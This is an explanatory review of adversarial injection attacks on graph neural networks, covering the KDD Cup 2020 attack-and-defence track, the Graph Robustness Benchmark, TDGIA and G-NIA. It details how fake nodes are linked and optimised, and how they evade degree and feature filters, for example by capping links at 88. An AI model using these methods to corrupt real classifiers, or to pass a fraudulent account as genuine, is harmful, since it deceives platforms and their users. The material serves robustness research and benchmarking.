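In 2020, one of the four tracks of the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, asked teams to attack and defend the classification of papers in a citation graph. Teams used injection attacks against defended models, on a graph more than 30 times the size of Pubmed. More than 4,500 teams registered across the four tracks, according to insideHPC's *KDD 2020 Recognizes Winning Teams of 24th Annual KDD Cup* (2020).

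### The task and the scoring

The organisers took the graph from AMiner, an academic search engine. The graph has 659,574 papers in 18 classes and 2,878,577 citation links. Each paper has 100 numerical features derived from the words in its title. The organisers published the classes of 609,574 papers and withheld those of the other 50,000, which were the targets.

A Tsinghua University group later published the graph together with the best entries, and THUDM's *GIAAD* lists the limits on an attack. The attacker could inject at most 500 nodes, each with at most 100 links to real papers or to other injected nodes. No feature could exceed 2 in absolute value. If every link went to a target, the attacker had 50,000 links, or exactly one per target, whereas AFGSM's tests had allowed 20 per target. The average paper in the graph has 8.7 links.

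The attacks were black-box evasion attacks, and teams worked from the graph and the published labels. Teams entered defences as well as attacks. The published collection contains 28 attacks, including one from each of the 12 teams whose defences it also contains.

Accounts of the scoring differ. According to THUDM, an attack's score is the average accuracy of the three defences that hold up best against it, and a defence's score is its average accuracy under the three best attacks. Zou and colleagues use a weighted average over all 12 defences, which they attribute to the competition. The defences are ranked by their accuracy under the attack, and the best gets a weight of 0.24, the next 0.18, and so on down to 0.01. Both rules favour attacks that work on the toughest defences. In the weighted average, the top three defences carry 54% of the weight. It is unclear which rule decided the prizes.

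Zou and colleagues also list a different feature limit, 1 instead of 2. Most likely 2 was the rule for competitors and 1 was a stricter limit for the researchers' own later experiments, since they describe setting their limit from the range of each dataset's features. Real features in this graph range from −1.74 to 1.63, so an injected paper can have values outside that range under a limit of 2 but not under a limit of 1.

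### SPEIT's attack

The winning team, SPEIT, published its attack. GRB, the code library of a benchmark that grew out of the competition, includes a version that first lays out the links in one of three ways and then optimises the features with the links fixed.

- *Random.* Each injected node links to targets drawn at random until it reaches its limit. Injected nodes do not link to one another.
- *Random-inter.* The program goes through a list of priority targets and links each one to a randomly chosen injected node that still has room. It uses any spare capacity for links among the injected nodes, starting with those that have the fewest links.
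- *Multi-layer.* The program places 90% of the injected nodes in a first layer, which links to targets and, if there is room, within itself. The other 10% form a second layer that has no links to targets. Each first-layer node links to up to ten second-layer nodes.

Under the competition's limits, the multi-layer design would have 450 first-layer nodes, each with 90 links to targets, and 50 second-layer nodes, each with about 90 links to the first layer. The first layer could link to at most 40,500 targets, leaving at least 9,500 with no injected neighbour. The second layer can influence a target only through a shared neighbour, as in AFGSM's indirect attacks.

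Random links miss even more targets. If an attacker draws 50,000 links at random over 50,000 targets, about 37% of the targets get none and about 26% get more than one. Random-inter can give every target exactly one link with the same budget, but then has none left to connect injected nodes to each other. Zou and colleagues report that spreading links evenly was the most common strategy among competitors.

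The random layout is the default in GRB. It is also the only one that the library's main attack routine can run, because the other two need a list of priority targets, which the routine does not supply. SPEIT's competition entry may have used a different layout.

To optimise the features, the attacker needs a surrogate model and a substitute for the hidden labels. The program uses the surrogate's own predictions on the clean graph. Let $\hat y_i$ be the class that the surrogate originally gave target $i$, and let $s_{i,\hat y_i}$ be its score for that class after the injection, normally the logarithm of a probability. The attacker solves

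$$\min_{X_I}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} s_{i,\hat y_i}(G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\min} \le X_I \le x_{\max}.$$

The injected features start at zero. At each step, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each injected feature would affect the average score, and adjusts all the features using Adam, a standard optimisation method. It then resets any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Because the features are continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of using it to rank 0/1 changes, as Greedy did.

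Sharing each injected node among many targets makes the problem harder. A node linked to 100 papers must use the same features against all of them, though they may belong to many different classes. A feature value that helps get one paper misclassified may make another harder to misclassify. AFGSM avoided this conflict by designing nodes for one target at a time.

Another team's attack, described in *Graph Adversarial Attacks and Defense* (Pham, Pham and Dang, 2020), used the same two stages. It chose links at random and then optimised features by gradient. It lowered the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 60% to 30%, but that GCN was the surrogate the team had used to design the attack.

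### How the defences worked

Most of the 12 defences filtered out suspicious nodes before classifying the targets. THUDM gives the examples of removing nodes with any feature above 0.4 in absolute value and removing nodes with more than 90 links.

To pass the feature filter, an attacker would have to keep features below 0.4, and so use only a fifth of the range that the competition allowed. In the inequality $k\,g > n\,m$ from the worked example, $g$ would fall to a fifth of its value, so the attacker would need five times as many nodes. Unless the defender exempts papers that were in the graph before the attack, the filter could also remove real papers, since some have features well above 0.4.

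The link filter barely limits an informed attacker, since 500 nodes with 90 links each still provide 45,000 links. It mainly catches attackers who use their full allowance of 100 links per node. The threshold makes sense only because defenders knew from the rules how many links an injected node could have, which a company running a real platform would not know.

Another common defence was to rescale features so that extreme values lose their influence. Some of the strongest teams used layer normalisation, which adjusts each node's list of numbers separately:

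$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$. Models usually follow this with a learned rescaling.

In the worked example, normalisation turns the genuine vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) into (1, −1), and the injected vectors (−2, 2) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1), so the extreme injected node has no more influence than the ordinary one. The original average includes three genuine vectors, so the attacker now needs four injected nodes to change the label instead of one. With 100 features, normalisation removes the overall size of an injected node's features but preserves their pattern of high and low values, which the attacker can still design.

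Other defences changed how the model combines neighbours. Some sampled a subset of each node's neighbours, as GraphSAGE did in the Reddit experiment. If a target has only one injected neighbour, the sample may omit it, which removes the attacker's direct influence on that target. SPEIT used TAGCN, a GNN that combines neighbourhoods of several sizes within each layer. Others used SGCN or APPNP, which spread information across many steps of the graph.

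Zou and colleagues expected this wider averaging to make a model less sensitive to a small disturbance near the target. But Zheng, Zou and colleagues later found in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) that SGCN and APPNP seemed sensitive to changes in the graph without added defences. Wider averaging dilutes the influence of a nearby injected node but also spreads it to papers further away, so it can make a model either more or less sensitive overall.

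### Results on plain and defended models

Zou and colleagues ran the 28 published attacks against the 12 defences. Most of the top attacks lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%. The most damaging attack against the defences, from the team u1234, lowered weighted accuracy by only 3.70 percentage points. The table shows this attack and five others.

| Attack | Mean of 12 defences | Best three | Weighted accuracy | Weighted loss |
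|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.54 | 70.02 | 68.57 | – |
| u1234 | 61.18 | 67.95 | 64.87 | 3.70 |
| NTT Docomo Labs | 60.21 | 68.80 | 66.27 | 2.30 |
| simongeisler | 60.02 | 68.59 | 66.29 | 2.28 |
| DaftStone | 63.91 | 68.50 | 67.02 | 1.55 |
| ADVERSAIRES | 63.44 | 68.85 | 67.09 | 1.48 |
| SPEIT | 61.97 | 69.49 | 67.32 | 1.25 |

The median loss across all 28 attacks was only about 1.1 points. u1234's attack did the most damage under both scoring rules, but the size of the loss depends on the rule and is 2.07 points for the best three defences. On the plain mean, simongeisler's attack did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 5.52 points. It evidently worked better on the weaker defences, which count for little in the weighted score.

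Even 5.52 points is far less than the 33 or more that the undefended GCN lost. The large effects reported for Greedy, NIPA and AFGSM were mainly on undefended models, and the competition showed that such results are a poor guide to how well an attack works against a defence. The defences could also be simple, since Zou and colleagues report that adding layer normalisation makes a GCN much more robust.

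But the small losses also make the defences look stronger than they are. THUDM chose these 12 because they had the highest average scores against the same attacks, and competitors had designed their nodes without knowing which filters the defences would use.

In their own experiments, Zou and colleagues capped injected nodes at 88 links to avoid the filters in most of the defences, which removed nodes with close to 100. With this cap, a simple gradient attack with random links lowered weighted accuracy by 3.53 points, and an adapted version of AFGSM by 3.83, more than any competition entry. They did not report the same attacks without the cap, so it is uncertain how much of these drops came from evading the filters. Their own method, TDGIA (2021), lowered weighted accuracy on the same defences by 8.08 points.

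The competition therefore showed that tests can overstate the strength of an attack if its target is undefended, or of a defence if the attackers don't know how it works.

### Why the winner's attack ranked ninth

insideHPC lists SPEIT first, ADVERSAIRES second and DaftStone third. In the results of Zou and colleagues, their attacks ranked ninth, fifth and fourth by weighted loss. None of the three most damaging attacks came from a team in the top three.

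The most likely explanation is that the final placings also counted the teams' defences. SPEIT could then have won with a moderately effective attack if its model held up well against the other teams' attacks. The published placings do not separate attack scores from defence scores, so this remains an inference. The later runs may also differ slightly from the official ones, because THUDM moved all the defences from their original software containers into a shared environment.

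SPEIT's open-source code also did more damage than the team's entry when Zou and colleagues ran it under their own limits. It lowered weighted accuracy by 2.44 points, almost twice the loss from the submitted nodes. The 88-link cap could explain the difference if SPEIT's entry had used nearly all of its permitted links and lost nodes to the filters. Differences in the surrogate model or the feature limit could also have contributed.

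### From the competition to a benchmark

Researchers can use GIAAD to test new attacks on the same 12 defences and new defences against the same 28 attacks. Qinkai Zheng, a member of the SPEIT team, then worked with Zou, KDD Cup co-chair Jie Tang and others on a broader test, the Graph Robustness Benchmark.

The competition's design was flawed because it gave defenders the entire clean graph, including the features and links of the 50,000 targets. A defender could memorise which papers were real and discard any new node at prediction time. To correct this, Zheng and colleagues required defenders to train without seeing the test nodes, so that genuine new papers and injected ones would both be unfamiliar.

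The other rules for injection attacks stay close to the competition's, and they also permit a limited number of queries to the model.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* sets separate injection limits for each of its five datasets. Each limit on injected nodes applies to an attack on one of three test groups, and an attacker who targets all three together can inject three times as many nodes.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Injected nodes per group | Links per injected node |
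|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 20 | 20 |
| grb-citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 30 | 20 |
| grb-flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 200 | 100 |
| grb-reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 500 | 200 |
| grb-aminer | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 500 | 100 |

To build the three test groups, Zheng and colleagues ranked the nodes of each graph by degree, set aside the top and bottom 5%, and divided the rest into three equal bands. From each band they drew one group containing 10% of the graph's nodes. The low-degree group is "easy" for the attacker and the high-degree group is "hard". In grb-aminer, the average degrees of the three groups are about 2, 5 and 13.

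To put the features of every dataset on a similar scale, the benchmark transforms each value $x$ into

$$x' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right).$$

The result always lies between −1 and 1, so a few very large values don't determine the range of values available to the attacker. Before this step, the Reddit features range from −28 to 121.

The benchmark also changed the weighting, giving the $i$th most accurate defence a weight proportional to $1/i^2$ in an attack's score. With ten defences, the best one carries about 65% of the total weight, compared with 24% in the competition's weighted score. An attack must therefore damage the best defence to score well, even if it ruins the other nine.

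### What the benchmark found

Low-degree nodes were again the most vulnerable. The table shows accuracy on grb-aminer for a graph attention network (GAT) without a defence and after adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs. The random attack gives injected nodes random features.

| Model and test group | No attack | Random | SPEIT | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, easy | 59.88 | 57.46 | 57.36 | 42.40 |
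| GAT, hard | 75.76 | 75.36 | 73.83 | 75.03 |
| GAT with adversarial training, easy | 59.67 | 59.56 | 59.54 | 59.54 |
| GAT with adversarial training, hard | 75.85 | 75.75 | 75.94 | 75.83 |

TDGIA lowered the plain GAT's accuracy by 17 points on easy targets and by less than one on hard targets. The attacker had about 0.76 links per target in both groups, so a difference in budget does not explain the gap.

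Optimising the injected nodes' features did not always make an attack stronger. Across the ten best models on grb-aminer's full test set, average accuracy was 66.65% with no attack, 65.75% under random injection, 65.87% and 65.86% under two standard gradient attacks, and 64.36% under SPEIT. Attacks on the smaller grb-cora could be much more damaging. Under SPEIT, a GCN with layer normalisation scored 88.55% on the hard group but only 48.06% on the easy group, where the attacker had 400 links to use against 268 targets that averaged about 1.5 links each.

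Adversarial training was the most effective defence on grb-aminer. The method in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* works as follows.

1. Train the model briefly on the clean training graph.
2. Inject nodes around the training nodes, and optimise their features for a few steps against the current model.
3. Update the model to classify the real training nodes correctly despite the injection.
4. Repeat with a new attack until training settles.

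The near-perfect protection in the table might not hold against an attacker who trained an adversarially hardened surrogate or used a larger budget. For every dataset, the practice attacks used the same number of injected nodes as an attack on one test group, the same cap on links and almost exactly the same feature range, so the defender had prepared for the right budget. The researchers also designed every test attack on a GCN surrogate.

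Zheng and colleagues also found that layer normalisation generally helped, and reported that these two simple methods outperformed earlier, specialised defences. Two of those defences, GNN-SVD and GNNGuard, could not run on the largest graphs because they required calculations on large dense matrices. But layer normalisation did little for the GAT on grb-aminer's easy group, where TDGIA reduced the normalised version's accuracy from 60.78% to 43.93%, almost as far as the plain version's.

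No model ranked first on all five datasets. Among models without a defence, GAT and GIN (a GNN designed to distinguish more graph structures) generally did best on several datasets. The injection budget affected how much damage the attacks did but left the rankings nearly the same, which supports comparing methods at one fixed budget.

The benchmark sets only basic limits on an attack and does not require the altered graph to look similar to the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* had required its modification attack to preserve the graph's degree distribution, and Sun and colleagues had used similar statistics to argue that NIPA would escape notice. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* argues that such comparisons make little sense for poisoning attacks. A defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who does not has nothing to compare the altered graph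 with. Even a defender who noticed an odd distribution would not know from it which nodes were fake. The researchers propose judging an attack by what a defender can observe, such as whether linked nodes have dissimilar features.

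## 2021: choosing where to attach and what features to carry

Most KDD Cup competitors spread their injected links evenly over the targets. TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack) instead picks the targets that a new link can influence most, and it did far more damage to the competition's defences than any entry did. G-NIA (generalizable node injection attack), also from 2021, attacks one target at a time by adding a single node with a single link.

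### Scoring the targets

TDGIA chooses links before features, so it has to judge a link without knowing what the injected node will contain. Consider one GNN layer that computes a weighted sum over the neighbours of a target $v$. Injecting nodes changes the sum by

$$\Delta f = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \Delta w_u\, h_u \;+\; \sum_{u \in I(v)} w_u\, h_u,$$

where $N(v)$ holds the original neighbours, $I(v)$ the injected ones, $w_u$ is the weight on a link and $h_u$ the neighbour's features. The attacker doesn't yet know the injected features, but can calculate their weight. The larger the weight, the more effect any features will have.

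In a GCN, the weight between the target and an injected node with $d$ links is $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}$. In a model that takes a plain average, it is $1/\deg(v)$. A black-box attacker does not know which of these applies, and Zou and colleagues combine them into one vulnerability score:

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}.$$

They set $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = 0.1$. If $d = 100$, a target of degree 1 scores $0.9/10 + 0.1 = 0.19$, almost nine times the score of a target of degree 25, which is $0.9/50 + 0.1/25 = 0.022$.

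Both terms shrink as the degree rises, so ranking targets by $\lambda_v$ alone is the same as listing them from the fewest links to the most, whatever the values of $k_1$ and $k_2$. The constants matter only because TDGIA also takes account of the surrogate's confidence:

$$\mu_v = (\alpha\, p_v + 1 - \alpha)\,\lambda_v, \qquad \alpha = 0.33.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate, run on the graph as attacked so far, assigns to the class it originally predicted for $v$. The factor in brackets ranges from 0.67 to 1, so it can reorder targets of similar degree. For example, a degree-2 target with $p_v = 0$ scores 0.076, less than the 0.085 of a degree-3 target with $p_v = 1$. But a degree-1 target scores at least 0.127, more than any target of higher degree.

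The confidence factor steers new links away from targets that are already misclassified. It also ranks a confidently classified target above a borderline one of the same degree, which looks like a mistake, because in the inequality $k\,g > n\,m$ from the worked example, a target with a small lead $m$ is easier to change. Zou and colleagues did not test the factor separately.

The score only roughly estimates a link's real weight because it leaves out the GCN's self-links and the new link itself. For a degree-1 target, the true GCN weight is about 0.06, not 0.1. The researchers extend their argument to deeper models by assuming that injection changes the weights only slightly, which is least accurate for the targets with few links that TDGIA favors. Neither error changes the order of targets by degree.

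More recent tests of modification attacks support the emphasis on degree. In more than 453,000 experiments for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found that attacks were less effective on high-degree nodes. They also warn that researchers often choose test targets partly by the model's confidence and partly at random, which may include too few high-degree nodes and inflate success rates. The 50 targets in the AFGSM tests were chosen this way.

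### Making harmful features

Once the links are in place, the attacker adjusts the injected features to lower $p_v$ across the targets. The usual loss for this is the average of $\ln p_v$, which SPEIT's program also minimised. Zou and colleagues object that the derivative of $\ln p_v$ is $1/p_v$, which grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. Targets that the attack has already won could then produce exploding gradients and make the optimisation unstable. Their replacement is

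$$L_v = \max(r + \ln p_v,\ 0)^2, \qquad r = 4.$$

Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018, the loss for that target and its gradient are both zero, so only the other targets affect the optimisation.

The explosion is milder than the derivative $1/p_v$ alone suggests. A GNN calculates $p_v$ from its class scores, and the derivative of $p_v$ with respect to the score of its own class is $p_v(1-p_v)$. Multiplying the two derivatives gives $1-p_v$, which never exceeds 1, although a program that calculates them separately could still have numerical problems. The larger problem is that the ordinary loss gives the largest gradients to targets whose labels have already changed. The table shows the size of the gradient on the class score under each loss. Only the relative sizes within a column matter, because the Adam optimiser rescales its steps.

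| $p_v$ | Ordinary loss | Smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |

The smooth loss has its largest gradient when $p_v$ is around 0.25, where the model may be close to changing its prediction. Both losses have small gradients for targets that the surrogate classifies with near certainty.

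The features also have to stay within the permitted range. A simple method is to cut off any value beyond the limit before the model receives it. But a small change to a value that is already too large then makes no difference to the model's output, so the gradient is zero and the feature stays stuck at the limit. TDGIA avoids this by optimising an unrestricted number $x$ and converting it into a feature:

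$$\text{feature} = \frac{\max+\min}{2} + \frac{\max-\min}{2}\,\sin x.$$

With limits of −1 and 1, the feature is $\sin x$. If $x$ overshoots $\pi/2$, the feature falls back from 1, and the gradient can still adjust $x$ because it is zero only at the turning points.

### The attack, batch by batch

TDGIA borrows sequential injection from AFGSM, but adds nodes in batches because optimising hundreds of nodes one at a time would take too long.

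1. Train a surrogate and record the class it predicts for each target.
2. Calculate the score $\mu_v$ of every target on the current graph.
3. Add a fifth of the injected nodes, and link them to the highest-scoring targets, with one link per target, until each new node has its full number of links.
4. Give the new nodes random features, and optimise these for 2,000 rounds with the smooth loss and the sine map.
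5. Return to step 2 until the node budget runs out.

For the competition graph, Zou and colleagues allowed 500 injected nodes with 88 links each, added in five batches of 100. Each batch therefore reaches 8,800 of the 50,000 targets, and the five batches supply 44,000 links. A target can receive a link from more than one batch. Injected nodes do not link to one another.

The researchers say that TDGIA usually takes less computation than training the surrogate, but their settings use 10,000 rounds for each. TDGIA is also slower than competing attacks. On the full grb-aminer test set, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* reports about 68 minutes for TDGIA and 16 for SPEIT.

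### Results and ablations

Zou and colleagues ran TDGIA against the 12 competition defences, and against seven models of their own on Reddit and on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. The seven included RobustGCN, a GCN variant designed to absorb small disturbances, and a GCN with layer normalisation. The table gives weighted accuracy, which gives the most weight to the most robust models. FGSM here is a gradient attack with random links.

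| Attack | KDD Cup | ogbn-arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.57 | 71.34 | 95.62 |
| SPEIT | 66.13 | 68.63 | 93.99 |
| FGSM | 65.04 | 68.62 | 93.80 |
| AFGSM, adapted | 64.74 | 66.96 | 93.61 |
| TDGIA | 60.49 | 58.53 | 88.14 |

TDGIA caused a drop of 8.08 points on the competition defences, about twice that of the adapted AFGSM, which had the same 88-link cap. It also lowered weighted accuracy by 12.81 points on ogbn-arxiv and 7.48 on Reddit. One of the seven models in those tests differed from the surrogate only in its training seed, which made it an easier target than an unknown model.

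The choice of links explains most of TDGIA's advantage. With the same feature optimisation, links chosen by score did almost twice as much damage as evenly spread or random links. The smooth optimisation helped less, raising the damage from 3.53 to 4.14 points for FGSM and from 3.83 to 4.09 for AFGSM.

Zou and colleagues also compared seven surrogates on the competition defences. The GCN with layer normalisation gave the best result, at 8.08 points, followed by APPNP at 6.81, GIN at 6.42 and RobustGCN at 6.04. GraphSAGE came last at 4.87. The researchers suggest that attacks designed on a GCN transfer well because most other GNNs are variants of it. A real attacker could not run this comparison against hidden defences, so the 8.08 points partly reflect choosing the best surrogate after seeing the results. But even with GraphSAGE as the surrogate, TDGIA did more damage than any competition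 entry.

Larger injections reduced accuracy much more. With 2,000 injected nodes, the accuracy of several of the seven models, including GraphSAGE, SGCN and APPNP, fell below 10%. Zou and colleagues point out that 2,000 is less than 5% of the number of targets. The attack looks larger when measured by links, since 2,000 nodes with about 100 links each provide around four links per target.

TDGIA was less dominant in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. On grb-aminer, it lowered the average accuracy of the ten best models by 5.84 points, compared with 2.29 for SPEIT. But weighted accuracy fell only from 68.11% to 65.74%, mainly because the most robust model, an adversarially trained graph attention network, lost 0.24 points.

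On the much smaller grb-cora, SPEIT ranked above TDGIA, where the ten models averaged about 72% under SPEIT and 75% under TDGIA. This may be because the attacker had about 1.5 links per target on grb-cora, compared with 0.76 on grb-aminer, and choosing targets matters less when there are enough links for all of them.

Researchers still use TDGIA as a baseline, for example in *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), but it is no longer the strongest attack against defended models. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) compared eight attacks on Cora and Citeseer, and TDGIA ranked at or near the bottom. Its injected nodes tend to be unlike their neighbours, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found that even simple defences could exploit this difference.

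### The 88-link cap and fixed filters

The cap that got TDGIA's nodes past the competition's link filters reduced the attacker's links by only 12%. A defender could lower the filter threshold, but that would remove more real papers, and an attacker who learned the new value could lower the cap again.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* applies a weaker form of Kerckhoffs' principle to this problem. In cryptography, the principle holds that a system should stay secure even when opponents know how it works. In the benchmark's version, a defence should stay partly effective against an attacker who knows something about it. A fixed limit on links fails even this weaker standard, because it offers no protection against a node just below the limit.

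A filter could look for a pattern instead of a large number. *GANI* (2022) points out that injection attacks usually give every new node the same number of links. Hundreds of new papers with exactly 88 links each would be suspicious in a graph where the average is 8.7, even if each paper passed the filter on its own. The attacker could easily vary the number of links from node to node.

TDGIA could give its injected nodes features as large as 1, so a defence that filtered out nodes with any feature above 0.4 could still have caught them.

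### G-NIA: one node with one link

TDGIA can lower overall accuracy while ignoring targets with many neighbours, but an attacker who wants to change the label of one particular account or product has to attack that node however many neighbours it has. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* studies this case. The attacker adds one node at prediction time, with a single link to either the target or one of its direct neighbours.

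The researchers first measured what such an attack could achieve regardless of cost. Their optimisation method, OPTI, treats the new node's features and link as free variables and adjusts them together by gradient. It minimises

$$Z_{t,y_t} - \max_{k \ne y_t} Z_{t,k},$$

the lead of the target's true class $y_t$ over the best-placed wrong class. With a separate optimisation for each target, OPTI made a GCN misclassify 100% of nodes in a sample of Reddit, 98.60% in a sample of ogbn-products (Amazon products that customers buy together) and 94.98% in Citeseer.

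OPTI optimised the attack on each target from scratch, which took 1.17 seconds per target, or 39 minutes for the roughly 2,000 Reddit posts in the test set. G-NIA replaces these repeated optimisations with a generator made of two small neural networks.

- The *feature network* receives the surrogate's representation of the target, together with the surrogate's weights for the true class and for the most likely wrong class. It outputs the new node's features, within the permitted range.
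- The *link network* receives those features and the same information about the target. It scores the target and each of its neighbours as a possible partner, and the highest score gets the link.

During training, the program attacks nodes with known labels, calculates the same loss as OPTI and adjusts both networks to reduce it. The trained generator then attacks new targets without further optimisation.

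Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing choice, so it provides no gradient for training the link network. G-NIA therefore uses a softer choice during training, called Gumbel-Top-k. A candidate with score $z_i$ receives the share

$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + \epsilon\, G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + \epsilon\, G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

$G_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The noise makes the program try different partners early in training, and then fades. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes the largest share towards 1 and the rest towards 0, but the shares still change smoothly with the scores, so a gradient exists. If the budget allows several links, the program repeats the choice and excludes the partners it has already picked. At attack time, it converts the shares into real links. It picks the words of an injected Citeseer paper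 in the same way.

### How often one node was enough

The table shows the percentage of test nodes that each model misclassified, including those it got wrong before the attack. For the GCN, the attacker had access to the target model. For the graph attention network (GAT) and APPNP, the researchers designed the injected nodes on a GCN surrogate and transferred them.

| Model and attack | Reddit sample | ogbn-products sample | Citeseer |
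|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 8.15 | 21.01 | 22.04 |
| GCN, G-NIA | 99.90 | 98.76 | 85.55 |
| GAT, no attack | 8.45 | 24.34 | 21.09 |
| GAT, AFGSM | 45.83 | 74.85 | 38.63 |
| GAT, G-NIA | 94.60 | 95.00 | 36.49 |
| APPNP, no attack | 6.65 | 18.58 | 19.91 |
| APPNP, AFGSM | 33.38 | 67.65 | 30.09 |
| APPNP, G-NIA | 99.85 | 99.14 | 28.91 |

G-NIA came close to OPTI's results and was nearly 500 times faster, taking 0.0025 seconds per target. This time excludes training the generator.

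The transferred attacks worked well on Reddit and ogbn-products, but on Citeseer they added only 15 points of error for the GAT and 9 for APPNP. Reddit and ogbn-products have continuous features, so the attacker can push each of them to its limit. Citeseer's features are 0 or 1, with a cap on how many can be 1. OPTI's success on Citeseer fell from 94.98% to 86.97% when the cap was the average paper's word count instead of the longest paper's.

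The same restriction weakened NIPA, which did about as well as random injection on Citeseer when the researchers converted its injected features to 0 or 1. They believe NIPA's published results came from giving fake papers continuous features that no real paper has.

The near-perfect scores on Reddit depend on how the researchers built the sample. They drew 12,000 posts at random and kept the largest connected component, in which a post has 3.7 links on average, compared with about 100 in the full graph. Random sampling removed most of each post's neighbours, which made the posts much easier to attack.

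Removing any part of G-NIA weakened the attack. On the Reddit sample, replacing its generated features with random ones weakened it most, and choosing the link at random cut its success by about half. When the link network could not use the injected features, the misclassification rate was only 62%. The choice of link matters even with a budget of one, because a link to a neighbour reaches the target only indirectly. Lan and Yuan's later attack avoids this choice by always linking the new node to the target, and it selects other nodes only if the budget allows more than one link.

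The evidence that a G-NIA node would go unnoticed is weak. The researchers reduced the features of real and injected nodes to two dimensions and plotted four examples. They concluded that the injected node was undetectable because it appeared among real ones. The plots do not compare the node with the neighbour it links to. The paper leaves open whether defences could detect the node and whether G-NIA works on models built to resist attack.

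### Lowering accuracy or changing one label

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across a graph has to reuse each injected node, so the node's features must work against many targets. G-NIA's results suggest that this weakens the attack. When one injected node had to attack three nearby targets on a GCN instead of one, the misclassification rate fell from 99.90% to 92.62% on Reddit and from 85.55% to 63.51% on Citeseer, even though the attacker could use more links. In the competition test, a TDGIA node used the same features against 88 targets.

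TDGIA causes more errors per injected node than single-target G-NIA, but fewer per link. It lowered the unweighted average accuracy of the competition defences from 65.54% to 55.00%, or about 5,270 more errors per defence on the 50,000 targets. With 500 nodes and 44,000 links, that is about ten new errors per node and one for every eight links. Single-target G-NIA causes at most one intended error per node, but it almost always succeeds on graphs with continuous features.

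The two attacks suit different attackers. TDGIA could damage a service's overall reliability, but it does not let the attacker choose which papers are mislabelled. G-NIA better suits someone who needs one fraudulent account to pass as genuine and gains little from errors elsewhere. A single new follower is also less conspicuous than 500 papers with 88 links each. G-NIA's higher success rates do not show that changing one label is easier in practice, because it was tested on small graphs and undefended models, while TDGIA was tested against defences that had withstood 28 other attacks.

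## 2022: injected nodes give themselves away by being unlike their neighbours

TDGIA evaded filters that looked for nodes with too many links. A defender can also check whether a node resembles its neighbours, and in 2022 Chen, Yang and colleagues showed that this check stops most injection attacks. The most damaging features usually make an injected node very different from its target. The researchers compared injection with modification in three theorems, then redesigned the attack to make injected nodes resemble their neighbours.

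### Replacing an added link with an added node

Theorem 1 states that, against a model without a defence, injection can do at least as much damage as modification if the injection attacker can add as many nodes as the modification attacker can make edits. The theorem assumes a linearised GNN with fixed weights, like the surrogate in AFGSM. It also assumes that every original node has at least one link, that both attackers choose optimally, and that both budgets are small compared with the graph.

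The proof turns each edit into an injected node. Suppose a modification attacker would link the target $u$ to an existing node $v$ of another class. The injection attacker instead adds a node $w$ and links it to both $u$ and $v$, which gives $w$ a degree of 3 with its self-link. In a one-layer model, $w$ has the same influence on $u$ as $v$ would have had if

$$\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3\,(\tilde d_u+1)}}=\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(\tilde d_v+1)(\tilde d_u+1)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad X_w=\sqrt{\frac{3}{\tilde d_v+1}}\;X_v .$$

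$w$ is an exact copy of $v$ if $v$ originally has one link, and a copy with every feature multiplied by 0.71 if $v$ has four. The factor never exceeds 1, so the features of $w$ stay within the permitted range as long as that range includes zero. The attacker can then optimise $X_w$ further to do more damage, whereas a modification attacker can change the features of $v$ only slightly.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to deeper linear models by induction. For deleted links and edited features, they attach the injected node only to the target, but they only sketch the argument for deleted links. For GNNs with non-linear layers, the result holds only on average, and only if every path through the network is equally likely to be active.

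The mapping has two gaps. First, if features must be 0 or 1, as in the original Cora, the attacker can't inject a node whose features are all scaled by 0.71. Second, the derivation matches the prediction only at $u$, but the formal definition requires a match at every original node. Since $w$ is also a neighbour of $v$, matching the effect at $v$ would require features based on those of $u$, and one node usually can't satisfy both conditions.

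### Is one injected node equal to one edit?

The theorem counts one injected node and one edit equally against the attacker's budget, which favours injection. In the Cora experiments, the attacker could inject 60 nodes with 20 links each, adding 1,200 links in total. A modification attacker with a budget of 60 edits could add only 60 links. Even in the proof, each edit becomes a node with two links and a full set of new features. The researchers also suggest merging similar injected nodes to save budget, but this works only because the extra links on a merged node don't count against the budget.

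Counting links instead of nodes would not necessarily reverse the result. In a one-layer model, the link from $w$ to $v$ is unnecessary, because an injected node linked only to $u$, with features $\sqrt{2/(\tilde d_v+1)}\,X_v$, has the same effect on $u$ as the edit and also uses one link. Modification still has an advantage when both $u$ and $v$ are targets, since one added link attacks both, while injection needs a separate node for each.

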